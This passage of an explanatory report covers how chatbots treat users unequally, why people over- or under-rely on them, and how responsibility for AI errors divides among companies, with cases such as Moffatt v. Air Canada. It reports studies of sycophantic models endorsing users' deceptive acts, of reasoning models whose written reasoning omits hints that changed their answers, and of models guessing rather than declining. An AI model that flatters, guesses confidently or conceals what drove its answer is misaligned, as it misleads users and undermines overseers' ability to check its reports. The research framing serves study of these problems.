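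| Average of all 13 | −0.79 | 64% |
| Telugu and Nepali | −1.22 | 54% |

Results differed for questions about local culture. On questions about China, models did better in Chinese than in English by 0.48, even though they did worse in Chinese by 0.44 on general questions. After adjusting for this weaker proficiency, the advantage of using the local language was 0.92 (0.48 + 0.44). The advantage was similar for Telugu and Nepali, at 0.95, but it did not make up for the models' poor command of those languages. Speakers of either language who know English would therefore get more accurate answers about their own culture by asking in English.

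These averages include many small models, and the strongest ones can close the gap in some settings. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered 171 of 172 medical exam questions correctly in both Spanish and English. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models from 2025, including GPT-5, on 433 engineering questions. For three of the four, accuracy in Persian and English differed by at most about five points. Neither exam provides much evidence about languages with less written material online. On a multilingual knowledge test, models score considerably lower on average in African languages, according to *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026).

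### When a user mentions a disability

A user who mentions a disability may want an answer that takes it into account. *AccessEval* (2025) reports that a judge model's quality ratings fell by more than 42% when questions mentioned a mobility impairment, compared with neutral versions. The answers often relied on outdated assumptions and did not suggest suitable accommodations.

Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, collected 345,000 answers from six models to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks after a tiring day. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining social invitations 74% of the time when the user mentioned autism and 16% of the time otherwise. Across the six models, mentioning autism made that advice about 2.4 times as common. The models also steered these users away from confrontations, new experiences and dates.

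To test whether stereotypes explained the change, the researchers also had users describe themselves as having the stereotypical trait, such as being introverted. The dilemmas where mentioning the trait changed the advice most were sometimes also those where mentioning autism did, but for several models the two effects were almost unrelated, so stereotypes explained only part of the change.

There is no single correct answer to whether a tired person should go out. Wohn and colleagues showed examples of chatbot advice to 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about it. Some found the cautious advice supportive, while others thought it infantilising and worried that it would isolate people. One said it "reads like neurotypical advice for autistics". All the models failed the standard of giving every user identical answers. If the standard is instead equal usefulness, the same advice could serve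 one of these people well and another badly, so a chatbot would do better to ask what the person wants from the evening than to infer it from a diagnosis.

### How researchers measure political slant

A chatbot may also serve people unequally by favouring one side in politics. Researchers usually test for this by giving a model a political questionnaire and comparing its answers with those of parties or politicians. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) compared how 66 models and 184 members of the Swiss National Council answered 75 policy questions from Smartvote, a Swiss service that matches voters with candidates. Earlier studies using similar questionnaires had placed models left of centre. But when Barmettler asked models to vote on real Swiss referendums, they agreed most with two parties nearer the centre, Die Mitte and the FDP, and less with the left.

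Two of the models voted no on 83% to 94% of referendums, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. On a badly balanced questionnaire, that tendency would look like an ideology. If 70 proposals were progressive and 30 conservative, a model that rejected everything would agree with a conservative on 70 questions and with a progressive on 30, so it would look conservative. If the proportions were reversed, it would look progressive.

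The language of a question can also change a model's answer. When Barmettler asked the same question in different languages, GPT-5.4 gave consistent answers 98% of the time, but one Mistral model only 50% of the time. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) sets out to test whether instructions, answer format and an assigned persona also change a model's position on the Political Compass, a popular online questionnaire.

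Any measure of slant also needs a neutral point. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) places it midway between left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets. Four models wrote "neutral" summaries of 1,018 political news reports, and the researchers compared each summary with each side's coverage of the same event. Most were about equally close to both. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) instead adapts Wikipedia's rule that an article should present significant viewpoints in proportion and avoid exaggerating fringe ones. The two approaches give different results when one side has the facts wrong. If outlets on one side reported that a safe vaccine was dangerous, an accurate summary would look slanted by the first measure and neutral by the second.

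Developers that test their own models for political bias have to decide what counts as neutral, as do governments that require political neutrality. OpenAI describes its approach in *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs*, which *Poli-Bias* (2026) cites. A low bias score from a developer means little to someone who rejects that developer's definition of neutral.

None of these measures compares how a chatbot treats users with different politics. Equal treatment could mean identical answers, so that a socialist and a conservative who ask whether rent control works get the same reply. It could mean equal accuracy, so that the evidence in each reply is right, whichever side it helps. It could also mean equal usefulness, which matters most when people ask for help with an argument. A speech the chatbot writes against rent control should then be as good as one it writes in favour. A model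 could meet all three standards and still score left of centre on a questionnaire.

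## Why people rely on language models too much or too little

A chatbot could give all its users equally good answers and still harm those who can't tell when it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Someone who avoids both has calibrated reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure these behaviours, uses a definition that requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference.

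### How an experiment measures reliance

The researcher has to know which advice is wrong, so most experiments use questions with known answers. For open-ended tasks, the researcher can plant mistakes. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which chatbot answers contained planted misinformation modelled on naturally occurring errors, such as invented facts and outdated information.

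Suppose a participant gets advice on 100 questions, and the advice is right on 80 and wrong on 20. The participant accepts the advice on 60 of the questions where it is right and 10 of those where it is wrong. Their under-reliance rate is the share of right advice they rejected, 20/80 or 25%, and their over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice they accepted, 10/20 or 50%.

In a stricter design, people answer before they see the chatbot's advice, which shows whether they already believed a falsehood that the chatbot repeats. Researchers can then count how often people switch from a wrong answer to correct advice, and how often they keep a right answer when the advice is wrong.

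Some studies, such as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), record only how often people use the AI's output. The participant above accepted 70 pieces of advice out of 100. Another participant could also accept 70, made up of 56 right pieces and 14 wrong ones, which is 70% of each kind and shows no ability to tell them apart. A questionnaire about trust is even less informative about reliance, because it measures people's attitudes rather than what they do.

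### Why more trust is the wrong goal

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. The system was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall assessment. Others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, a written explanation, or both.

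Showing people both the breakdown and the explanation mainly made the system more persuasive. They accepted 77.4% of correct advice, up from 67.8% when they saw neither, but they also overrode less of the wrong advice, 35.4% instead of 43.8%.

On balance, the added trust still helped. If a good decision means accepting right advice or overriding wrong advice, the share of good decisions rose from 62% (0.75 × 67.8 + 0.25 × 43.8) to 67%. But the benefit depends on how often the system is right. If that share is p, the same change in behaviour gains 9.6 × p percentage points and loses 8.4 × (1 − p), so the added trust does harm when p is below about 47%.

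The calculation also treats both mistakes as equally harmful. If accepting wrong advice did four times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the break-even point would rise to 78%, and the participants would have been better off without the extra information. The right level of trust therefore differs between a hospital and a film recommendation service, even if their systems are equally accurate.

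When a company makes its product more appealing but no more accurate, it creates what Jacovi and Miller call unwarranted trust. Lowering trust across the board is no better, because people can also trust a model too little. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which people kept rejecting correct AI predictions even when the predictions came with explanations.

### Fluent prose and confident wording

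A clear, well-organised answer about a drug is weak evidence that the person who wrote it knows the subject, but a language model writes just as clearly when it has the facts wrong. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to judge answers to medical questions. Doctors had written some of the answers. A language model had written the others, which physicians had sorted into accurate and inaccurate ones.

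Participants could not reliably tell the model's answers from the doctors'. They rated even the model's inaccurate answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors', and said they were likely to follow them. These are ratings and stated intentions, and nobody's health depended on them. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of style, since the answers could differ in length and content too.

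Steyvers and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of explanation length in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra text did not improve accuracy.

The wording of an answer also affects how much people rely on it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers opened with a first-person expression of doubt, like the title's, participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Further analysis suggested that participants were less likely to accept wrong answers, although they still accepted many. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

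The confident tone that chatbots use by default can lead people to rely on them too much. Expressions of doubt help only if they appear in the answers that are more likely to be wrong. If a model hedged every answer, users couldn't tell which ones to check.

### Agreement with the user

People reasonably gain confidence when an independent adviser agrees with them. Suppose someone faces a yes-or-no question and has a hunch that is right 60% of the time. They consult an adviser who is right 80% of the time whatever the person thinks. If the adviser agrees, the chance that the hunch is right rises to

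(0.6 × 0.8)/(0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 86%.

Now suppose the adviser echoes the person half the time and gives its own view the other half. It will agree with a right hunch 90% of the time and with a wrong one 60%, so its agreement raises the chance that the hunch is right to only 69%. A person who doesn't know about the echoing will think the chance is 86%.

Researchers call language models' tendency to agree with users sycophancy. Post-training encourages it because the human raters whose preferences guide that stage tend to like agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, including when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

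They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. Personal conflicts have no agreed correct answers, so the experiments did not strictly measure over-reliance, but they show why developers can't use customer satisfaction to measure reliability. Training a model on users' ratings could raise those ratings while making the problem worse.

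### A humanlike manner

Cohn and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, had 2,165 American adults use a simulated language model. Some only read its answers, while others also heard a voice read them aloud. The model referred to itself as either "I" or "the system". Participants who heard the voice found the system more humanlike and rated its information as more accurate, though the information was the same. Saying "I" raised the accuracy ratings in only one of the situations tested, but in the experiment on doubt it made people more careful. A humanlike manner can therefore make people more likely to heed a warning as well as to believe a false claim.

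A friendlier model may also be less accurate. In *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to sound warmer, and the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. Users who take warmth as a reason to trust a model would therefore trust these models more even though they had become less accurate.

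### Explanations that persuade without informing

In an experiment with 308 participants, explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. The experiment, reported by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), is highlighted in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). Explanations ought to help people spot mistakes, because bad reasoning is often easier to recognise than a bad conclusion, and participants did rely less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

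The used-car experiment found something similar with a different kind of evidence. Participants who could see that the photographs and specifications pointed to the same assessment followed the system more. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed, so agreement did not indicate that the system was more likely to be right. Seeing the sources disagree did not change people's decisions.

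A written explanation may also describe reasoning that had little or nothing to do with the answer, so users who check the explanation may not be checking what led to the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old. Karvonen and Marks saw a similar pattern in hiring, where a candidate's race or gender could change a model's decision without appearing in its reasons.

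### What a hallucination rate measures

A model that lacks a fact can say so or guess, and a guess usually reads just like knowledge. One widely quoted measure of guessing comes from a test of factual recall, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models, asks questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering. Each response is right, wrong, partly right or a refusal to answer. The firm defines the hallucination rate as

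wrong/(wrong + partly right + declined).

The rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not answer correctly, which also include those it declined to answer or answered only partly.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

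The 59% figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, not among all questions. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, answered 48 of every 100 questions correctly. Its 4% rate applies to the other 52, so it answered about two wrongly (0.04 × 52) and declined or partly answered the remaining 50.

The same arithmetic works for other models. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and any two of these numbers determine the rest. The last column of the table shows how often a definite answer was wrong, excluding refusals and partly right answers.

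| Model and effort setting | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Definite answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | 65 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 79 | 12 | 57% | 13% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly and so has fewer left to guess at. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-most right answers, after Fable 5.2, so it got between 65 and 79 of every 100 questions right. With a hallucination rate of 59%, it would have given wrong answers to roughly 12% to 21% of all the questions.

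The last column is the most useful for a user deciding whether to believe an answer. It also shows that Gemini 4 Argon's caution would leave half of its users' questions without a full answer. A lawyer might accept that trade-off, but someone asking trivia questions might not.

Artificial Analysis made the questions hard on purpose and removed those that most models could answer, so these figures do not predict the error rate in ordinary use. They do show that developers can change how much a model guesses. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September, with no loss of accuracy. The rate rose to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra, so a newer version can also guess more. When the test launched in November 2025, even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

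### What people say and what they do

A Pew Research Center survey in June 2026 found that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, but only 16% expect AI to benefit society (TechSpot, *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society*, 2026). *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports higher use in a May survey by Elon University, in which 65% of adults said they had used a language model in the past week. Among users, 39% said they were becoming too dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22% said they had felt manipulated.

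Young people's opinions of AI also conflict with their use of it. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young American adults are the most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for them personally. Yet according to Press Gazette, the Reuters Institute's international survey, *Digital News Report 2026*, found that 16% of people under 35 got news from chatbots every week, compared with 7% of older people.

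About a fifth of people in that survey said they trusted answers from chatbots, while 37% said they trusted the news in general. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 44% of those who use chatbots for news trust AI-generated news, and that only 4% regularly click through to the original sources.

They don't seem to believe that the answers are always right. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports Pew figures from December showing that 57% of Americans who get news this way said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes. That figure can reflect only the errors people noticed. Together, these results suggest that many people know chatbots make mistakes but still seldom check a particular answer. This pattern is consistent with over-reliance, though the results don't measure it directly.

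This evidence is weaker than an experiment's, though, because the surveys cover different countries and rely on people describing their own habits. Small changes in the question also affect the results. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a third of people asked about AI answers in search engines, across six countries, said they consistently clicked through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never did. Someone who reads a football score in an AI answer also has little reason to open the source.

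People check more when checking is part of the job. The software engineers in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) generally checked the code that models wrote for them. They showed dependence earlier in the process, by increasingly asking a model before they looked at documentation or asked a colleague. Engineers can also run code to see whether it works, which a reader can't do with medical advice.

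### Why human reviewers miss errors

Organisations often respond to worries about AI by promising that a person will check its output, and some laws require a human role. The reviewer then has to check output for hours at a time, a task that participants in these experiments do badly.

Rare errors are harder to catch than common ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this for images in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*. Volunteers looking for a target among cluttered objects missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, and 30% of the time when only 1% did. If reviewers of text behave similarly, they will miss a larger share of a model's mistakes as those mistakes become rarer. Fewer errors would still get through overall (30% of 1% is 0.3%, while 7% of 50% is 3.5%), but the organisation couldn't assume that review had caught the few the model still made.

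The errors are also well written. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, compare finding a mistake in professional-sounding AI text to looking for discoloured pixels in a photograph. A tired human writer often leaves signs of trouble, such as a clumsy sentence or a gap in the argument, but a court case invented by a model has a plausible name and a correctly formatted citation.

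Checking a model's output also takes time. Suppose a clerk reviews 200 AI summaries a day, of which two contain a serious mistake. If comparing a summary with its source takes five minutes, checking all 200 would take nearly 17 hours. The clerk therefore has to skim, which mostly tests whether a summary reads well. Percy and d'Avila Garcez argue that thorough human checks would largely undo the productivity gains that led the organisation to buy the system.

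Expertise gives people only limited protection against following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists assigned the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 46% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were correct only 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. The study did not involve a language model, but it tested the radiologists on a task they did professionally.

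Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. This is a demanding comparison, because a pair can do better than the unaided person and still do worse than the AI. But the result means that adding a person to a more accurate system can introduce mistakes as well as remove them.

A reviewer also needs the power to act. Percy and d'Avila Garcez describe a therapist who supervises several chatbots and takes over when one of them gives a response that is on a list of warning signs. The therapist knows little about the conversation but may be responsible for the outcome. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care*, conclude that safe use in hospitals cannot depend on individual vigilance. They want hospitals to record what the model wrote and what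 the clinician changed, and to give staff a clear way to report doubtful outputs. Hospitals could at least use these records to identify reviewers who never change anything. Yang and Xu argue for these measures but do not test them.

### Which remedies improve decisions

A useful remedy has to reduce over-reliance without causing as much under-reliance, and many don't. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three remedies in an experiment with 400 people, who answered logic questions from a law school admission test or estimated quantities in pictures. One group saw a permanent disclaimer, another saw highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and a third got advice that implied the answer without stating it. These measures reduced over-reliance but generally did not make reliance more appropriate overall. In some conditions, people grew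 more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice.

Plain expressions of doubt have worked better. They improved accuracy in the experiment with 404 people, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording of each explanation matched the model's internal confidence. The highlighting may have failed because a model's uncertainty about a word differs from its uncertainty about a claim, or because readers didn't know how to use it, but nobody has established which.

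In the experiment with 308 people, participants also relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources. The benefit is probably smaller outside the laboratory, because few people open the links, and a link can make an answer look reliable to those who don't. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) adds that a model may misrepresent the source it cites, so a link to a real page is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

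Making people think before they see an AI's advice reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested 199 people on a task about meal nutrition. In some versions, participants had to decide for themselves first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask to see it. Participants using these versions accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who simply got a suggestion with an explanation. They also gave the lowest ratings to the versions that helped them most, so companies competing for users have a reason to leave such steps out.

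Training alone seems to be a weak safeguard against relying too much on language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each diagnosed six written cases with the help of ChatGPT. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The errors lowered scores despite the training, but every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so it can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

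Organisations could use planted errors like these to test their own safeguards. An insurer or hospital could insert known mistakes into the summaries its staff review, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove the mistakes before anyone acts on them. It should also count the correct summaries that reviewers reject, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted mistake.

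## How responsibility divides among developer, vendor, deployer and user

A reviewer who approves a chatbot's mistake is the last of several people who could have prevented it. Others trained the model, built the product, decided to buy it and set the number of answers one reviewer must check in a day. When the mistake harms someone, each of them can usually blame someone else.

### Many hands and the nearest human

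In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied "the problem of many hands" to computing. The political theorist Dennis Thompson had used the phrase for governments where so many officials contribute to a decision that none of them seems to answer for it. One of Nissenbaum's examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programming errors, missing hardware safeguards and poor testing all contributed, so no one person's mistake explained the injuries. Nissenbaum argued that the problem gets worse when people accept software bugs as inevitable or blame the computer, and when software companies claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them.

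Sometimes the wrong person gets the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes people who are blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which many people blamed the operators. A light on their control panel had gone out when a valve received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open. The therapist in Percy and d’Avila Garcez's example, who supervises several chatbots at once, could be blamed in the same way.

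### Why a supply chain is harder to hold to account

The people in Nissenbaum's problem of many hands could all work for one company, whose managers can order staff to explain what they did. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh examine what happens when those people work for separate companies linked by flows of data.

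A vendor that rents a model never possesses it, and the developer can alter it between one request and the next. The vendor is therefore less able to inspect and test the model before selling its product than a carmaker is with the brakes it buys. Cobbe and her colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the chain beyond which a company cannot see. A bank, for example, may know its vendor well but not know which other companies the vendor relies on. The chain may also cross borders, which makes it harder to determine whose law applies. Because a few large companies supply many of the others, a small customer has little power to demand information or better terms.

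### A false answer about a loan

Suppose a bank puts a loan assistant on its website. A developer trained the underlying model, and a software vendor added instructions and a tool that searches the bank's documents. An applicant asks whether she can repay a fixed-rate loan early without a charge. The assistant wrongly tells her she can. The bank charges 2% of the remaining balance for early repayment. A bank employee approves her application after reading a summary that leaves out her question. Two years later she sells her home, repays the remaining $150,000 and gets a bill for $3,000.

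| | What they could know | What they could change | What record they hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How often the model makes mistakes in general, but not the bank's charges | The model, and whether customers get notice of changes | Test results, version history |
| Vendor | How the assistant performs on sample loan questions | Instructions, document search, automatic checks | Settings, and which documents the assistant retrieved |
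| Bank | The real charges, and complaints from other customers | Which topics the assistant may discuss, staffing, refunds | Chat transcript, loan file, complaints |
| Employee | What the summary shows | Whether this application goes ahead | A note of the approval |
| Applicant | What the assistant told her, and the contract if she reads it | Whether she asks a person or signs | The contract, perhaps a screenshot |

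No party has everything needed to explain the answer. An investigator would want the transcript from the bank, the retrieved documents from the vendor and the model version from the developer.

Those records would affect the verdict. If the bank gave the vendor an out-of-date list of charges, the fault is mainly the bank's. If the list was right but the search returned a page about a different loan, the fault is mainly the vendor's. If the model received the right page and contradicted it, the developer supplied a faulty component, but the vendor and the bank both knew that language models make such mistakes and could have tested for them. The employee whose name is on the approval could not have seen the error in any of these cases.

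### When the model changes without notice

Suppose the vendor tested the assistant before launch and it got 1% of questions about charges wrong. The developer later replaces the model without changing its name, and the error rate rises to 5%. If the assistant answers 1,000 such questions a day, wrong answers rise from 10 to 50 a day, although neither the vendor nor the bank has changed anything.

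The bank still owes the applicant an answer, because she dealt with the bank. But the update may change who should ultimately bear the cost. If the developer offered a fixed version and the vendor chose automatic updates to save work, the vendor took the risk. If the developer offered no fixed version and gave no notice, much of the responsibility moves to the developer. If the bank received a notice and did not retest, that responsibility moves back to the bank. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs to know which version produced the applicant's answer and who knew about the change.

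Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) say in *LAAF*, a review of research on accountability for language models, that accountability most often breaks down at the boundary between the developer and its customers. An organisation that uses a model has no authority over the developer and usually cannot make it announce updates. The organisation can choose another model, negotiate a clause requiring notice, or rely on any duties the law imposes on the developer.

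The bank can also look for changes itself. Suppose it puts 100 randomly chosen test questions to the assistant every night and raises an alarm if the assistant gets four or more wrong. The alarm would go off on about 2% of nights at the old error rate and about 74% at the new one, so the bank would probably notice the change within a day or two. If the bank could afford this test but did not run it, the lack of notice is a weaker excuse for not knowing about the change.

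### Two proposals for organising accountability

In 2021, Percy and d'Avila Garcez helped write a framework for AI accountability that centred on the team building an application. They now propose revising it so that each company in the supply chain answers for its own contribution. A developer would supply documentation, test results and guarantees. Its customers would rely on these through contracts, and independent assessors would check them.

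They also want organisations to monitor what happens after release, since systems often behave differently in use than in tests, and to collect reports from users and outside groups. In the loan case, a complaint to one bank could lead the vendor to check the assistants it had sold to other customers.

The remaining change Percy and d'Avila Garcez propose is to make users accountable. They imagine a public agency that buys a tool to find security threats in public messages. Staff gradually turn it to monitoring the whole population, and some find ways around its safeguards. The developer did not choose those uses and may not see them. Percy and d'Avila Garcez insist that holding users accountable does not shift blame away from developers. That is reasonable for staff who deliberately defeat a safeguard, but the loan applicant only asked an ordinary question. A rule that treated both as "users"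 would risk blaming her for failures she had little control over.

The agency is hypothetical, so the example cannot show that these changes would catch problems sooner. Percy and d'Avila Garcez also warn that private contracts and audits could become fragmented, be done for show or be controlled by the largest companies, and that some risks may need regulation.

Chaturvedi and colleagues searched five databases for work published between January 2022 and March 2026, and narrowed 4,512 records to 122 studies. They used these studies to build a four-layer framework, in which each layer has its own records and responsible people. The layers cover where the model came from, how the application uses it, how people review its output, and how the organisation investigates and remedies harm. Every consequential decision should be traceable to a named person, and monitoring should continue after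 launch.

They report four gaps in the research:

- Studies call for a human in the loop without specifying what that person reviews, with what information and with what authority to overrule the system.
- Researchers have no shared measures of accountability, although they have many for errors and bias.
- Technical research and research on governance remain largely separate.
- Few studies test whether human oversight stops harmful outputs, or whether responding to an incident leads to lasting change.

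Methods closest to the model, such as logging and retrieving documents, are the most developed. Researchers give the least attention to enforcement and to remedies for people harmed. Only 28 of the 122 studies scored high on the reviewers' quality scale, and nobody has tested the new framework in a real organisation. The framework also assumes that a person reads each output before anyone acts on it. For agents, which may act before anyone can review the output, Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest advance authorisation, limits on the number of actions and a way to undo them.

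### Whether shared responsibility becomes nobody's

Naming many responsible parties can make the problem of many hands worse. If the developer, vendor and bank each owe the applicant $1,000, she must pursue three companies to recover her $3,000. If each claim costs $1,200 to bring, none is worth bringing, and none of the companies pays.

The result is different if the bank owes her the full $3,000. She then keeps $1,800 after the costs of one claim, and the bank can seek repayment from its vendor. If 400 customers each lost the same amount because of the same false answer, the bank owes $1.2 million, which gives it a reason to find out what went wrong. Unlike the customers, it also has a contract with the vendor. Many legal systems have a similar rule, called joint and several liability, under which a victim may recover the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers.

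The objection therefore holds for schemes that divide responsibility into shares and leave the victim to pursue each party, but it is weaker against a scheme that gives the victim one party to approach first. Under that scheme, however, the bank pays for failures it could not control if the vendor's and developer's contracts cap what they owe. A refund alone also does not satisfy Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires someone to explain what happened. The bank could quietly pay every claim while the same fault continued at other banks.

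### Air Canada answers for its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal considered whether a company was responsible for false advice from its website. On the day his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not apply the discount after travel.

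Moffatt paid about $1,640 (Canadian) for flights in both directions and asked for a partial refund, which Air Canada refused. He sent a screenshot of the chat, and an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the linked page. The airline later offered him a $200 coupon, which he declined.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him inaccurate information, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable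 submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site.

Rivers also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the linked page, because Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The loan applicant could make a similar argument, although her signed contract might give the bank a better defence than a web page gave Air Canada. The decision does not bind other courts, and no supplier of the chatbot took part, so Rivers did not have to divide responsibility between companies. Air Canada gave Rivers no information about the technology, and the decision does not identify the chatbot as a language model. The conversation predates ChatGPT's release.

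### A vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley sued a software vendor, Workday, rather than the employers that used its product to collect and screen job applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleged in 2023 that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

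American employment discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California partly disagreed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, had argued that Workday was an employment agency. Lin rejected that theory because employment agencies find candidates for employers, and Mobley had found the jobs himself. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, so Workday could be liable if employers had given it the job of rejecting or advancing applicants.

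Lin compared this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort staff by date of birth and then excludes everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the software only carried out the employer's rule. Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

Lin also asked what would happen if a vendor secretly built a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer unaware of the tool's purpose could not be liable for intentional discrimination. Without liability for agents, it seemed that nobody would be liable. An earlier case had ruled out claims against individual supervisors, partly because an employer that was itself liable would control its staff. Lin found that this reasoning did not fit an outside company whose customers did not tightly control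 its software.

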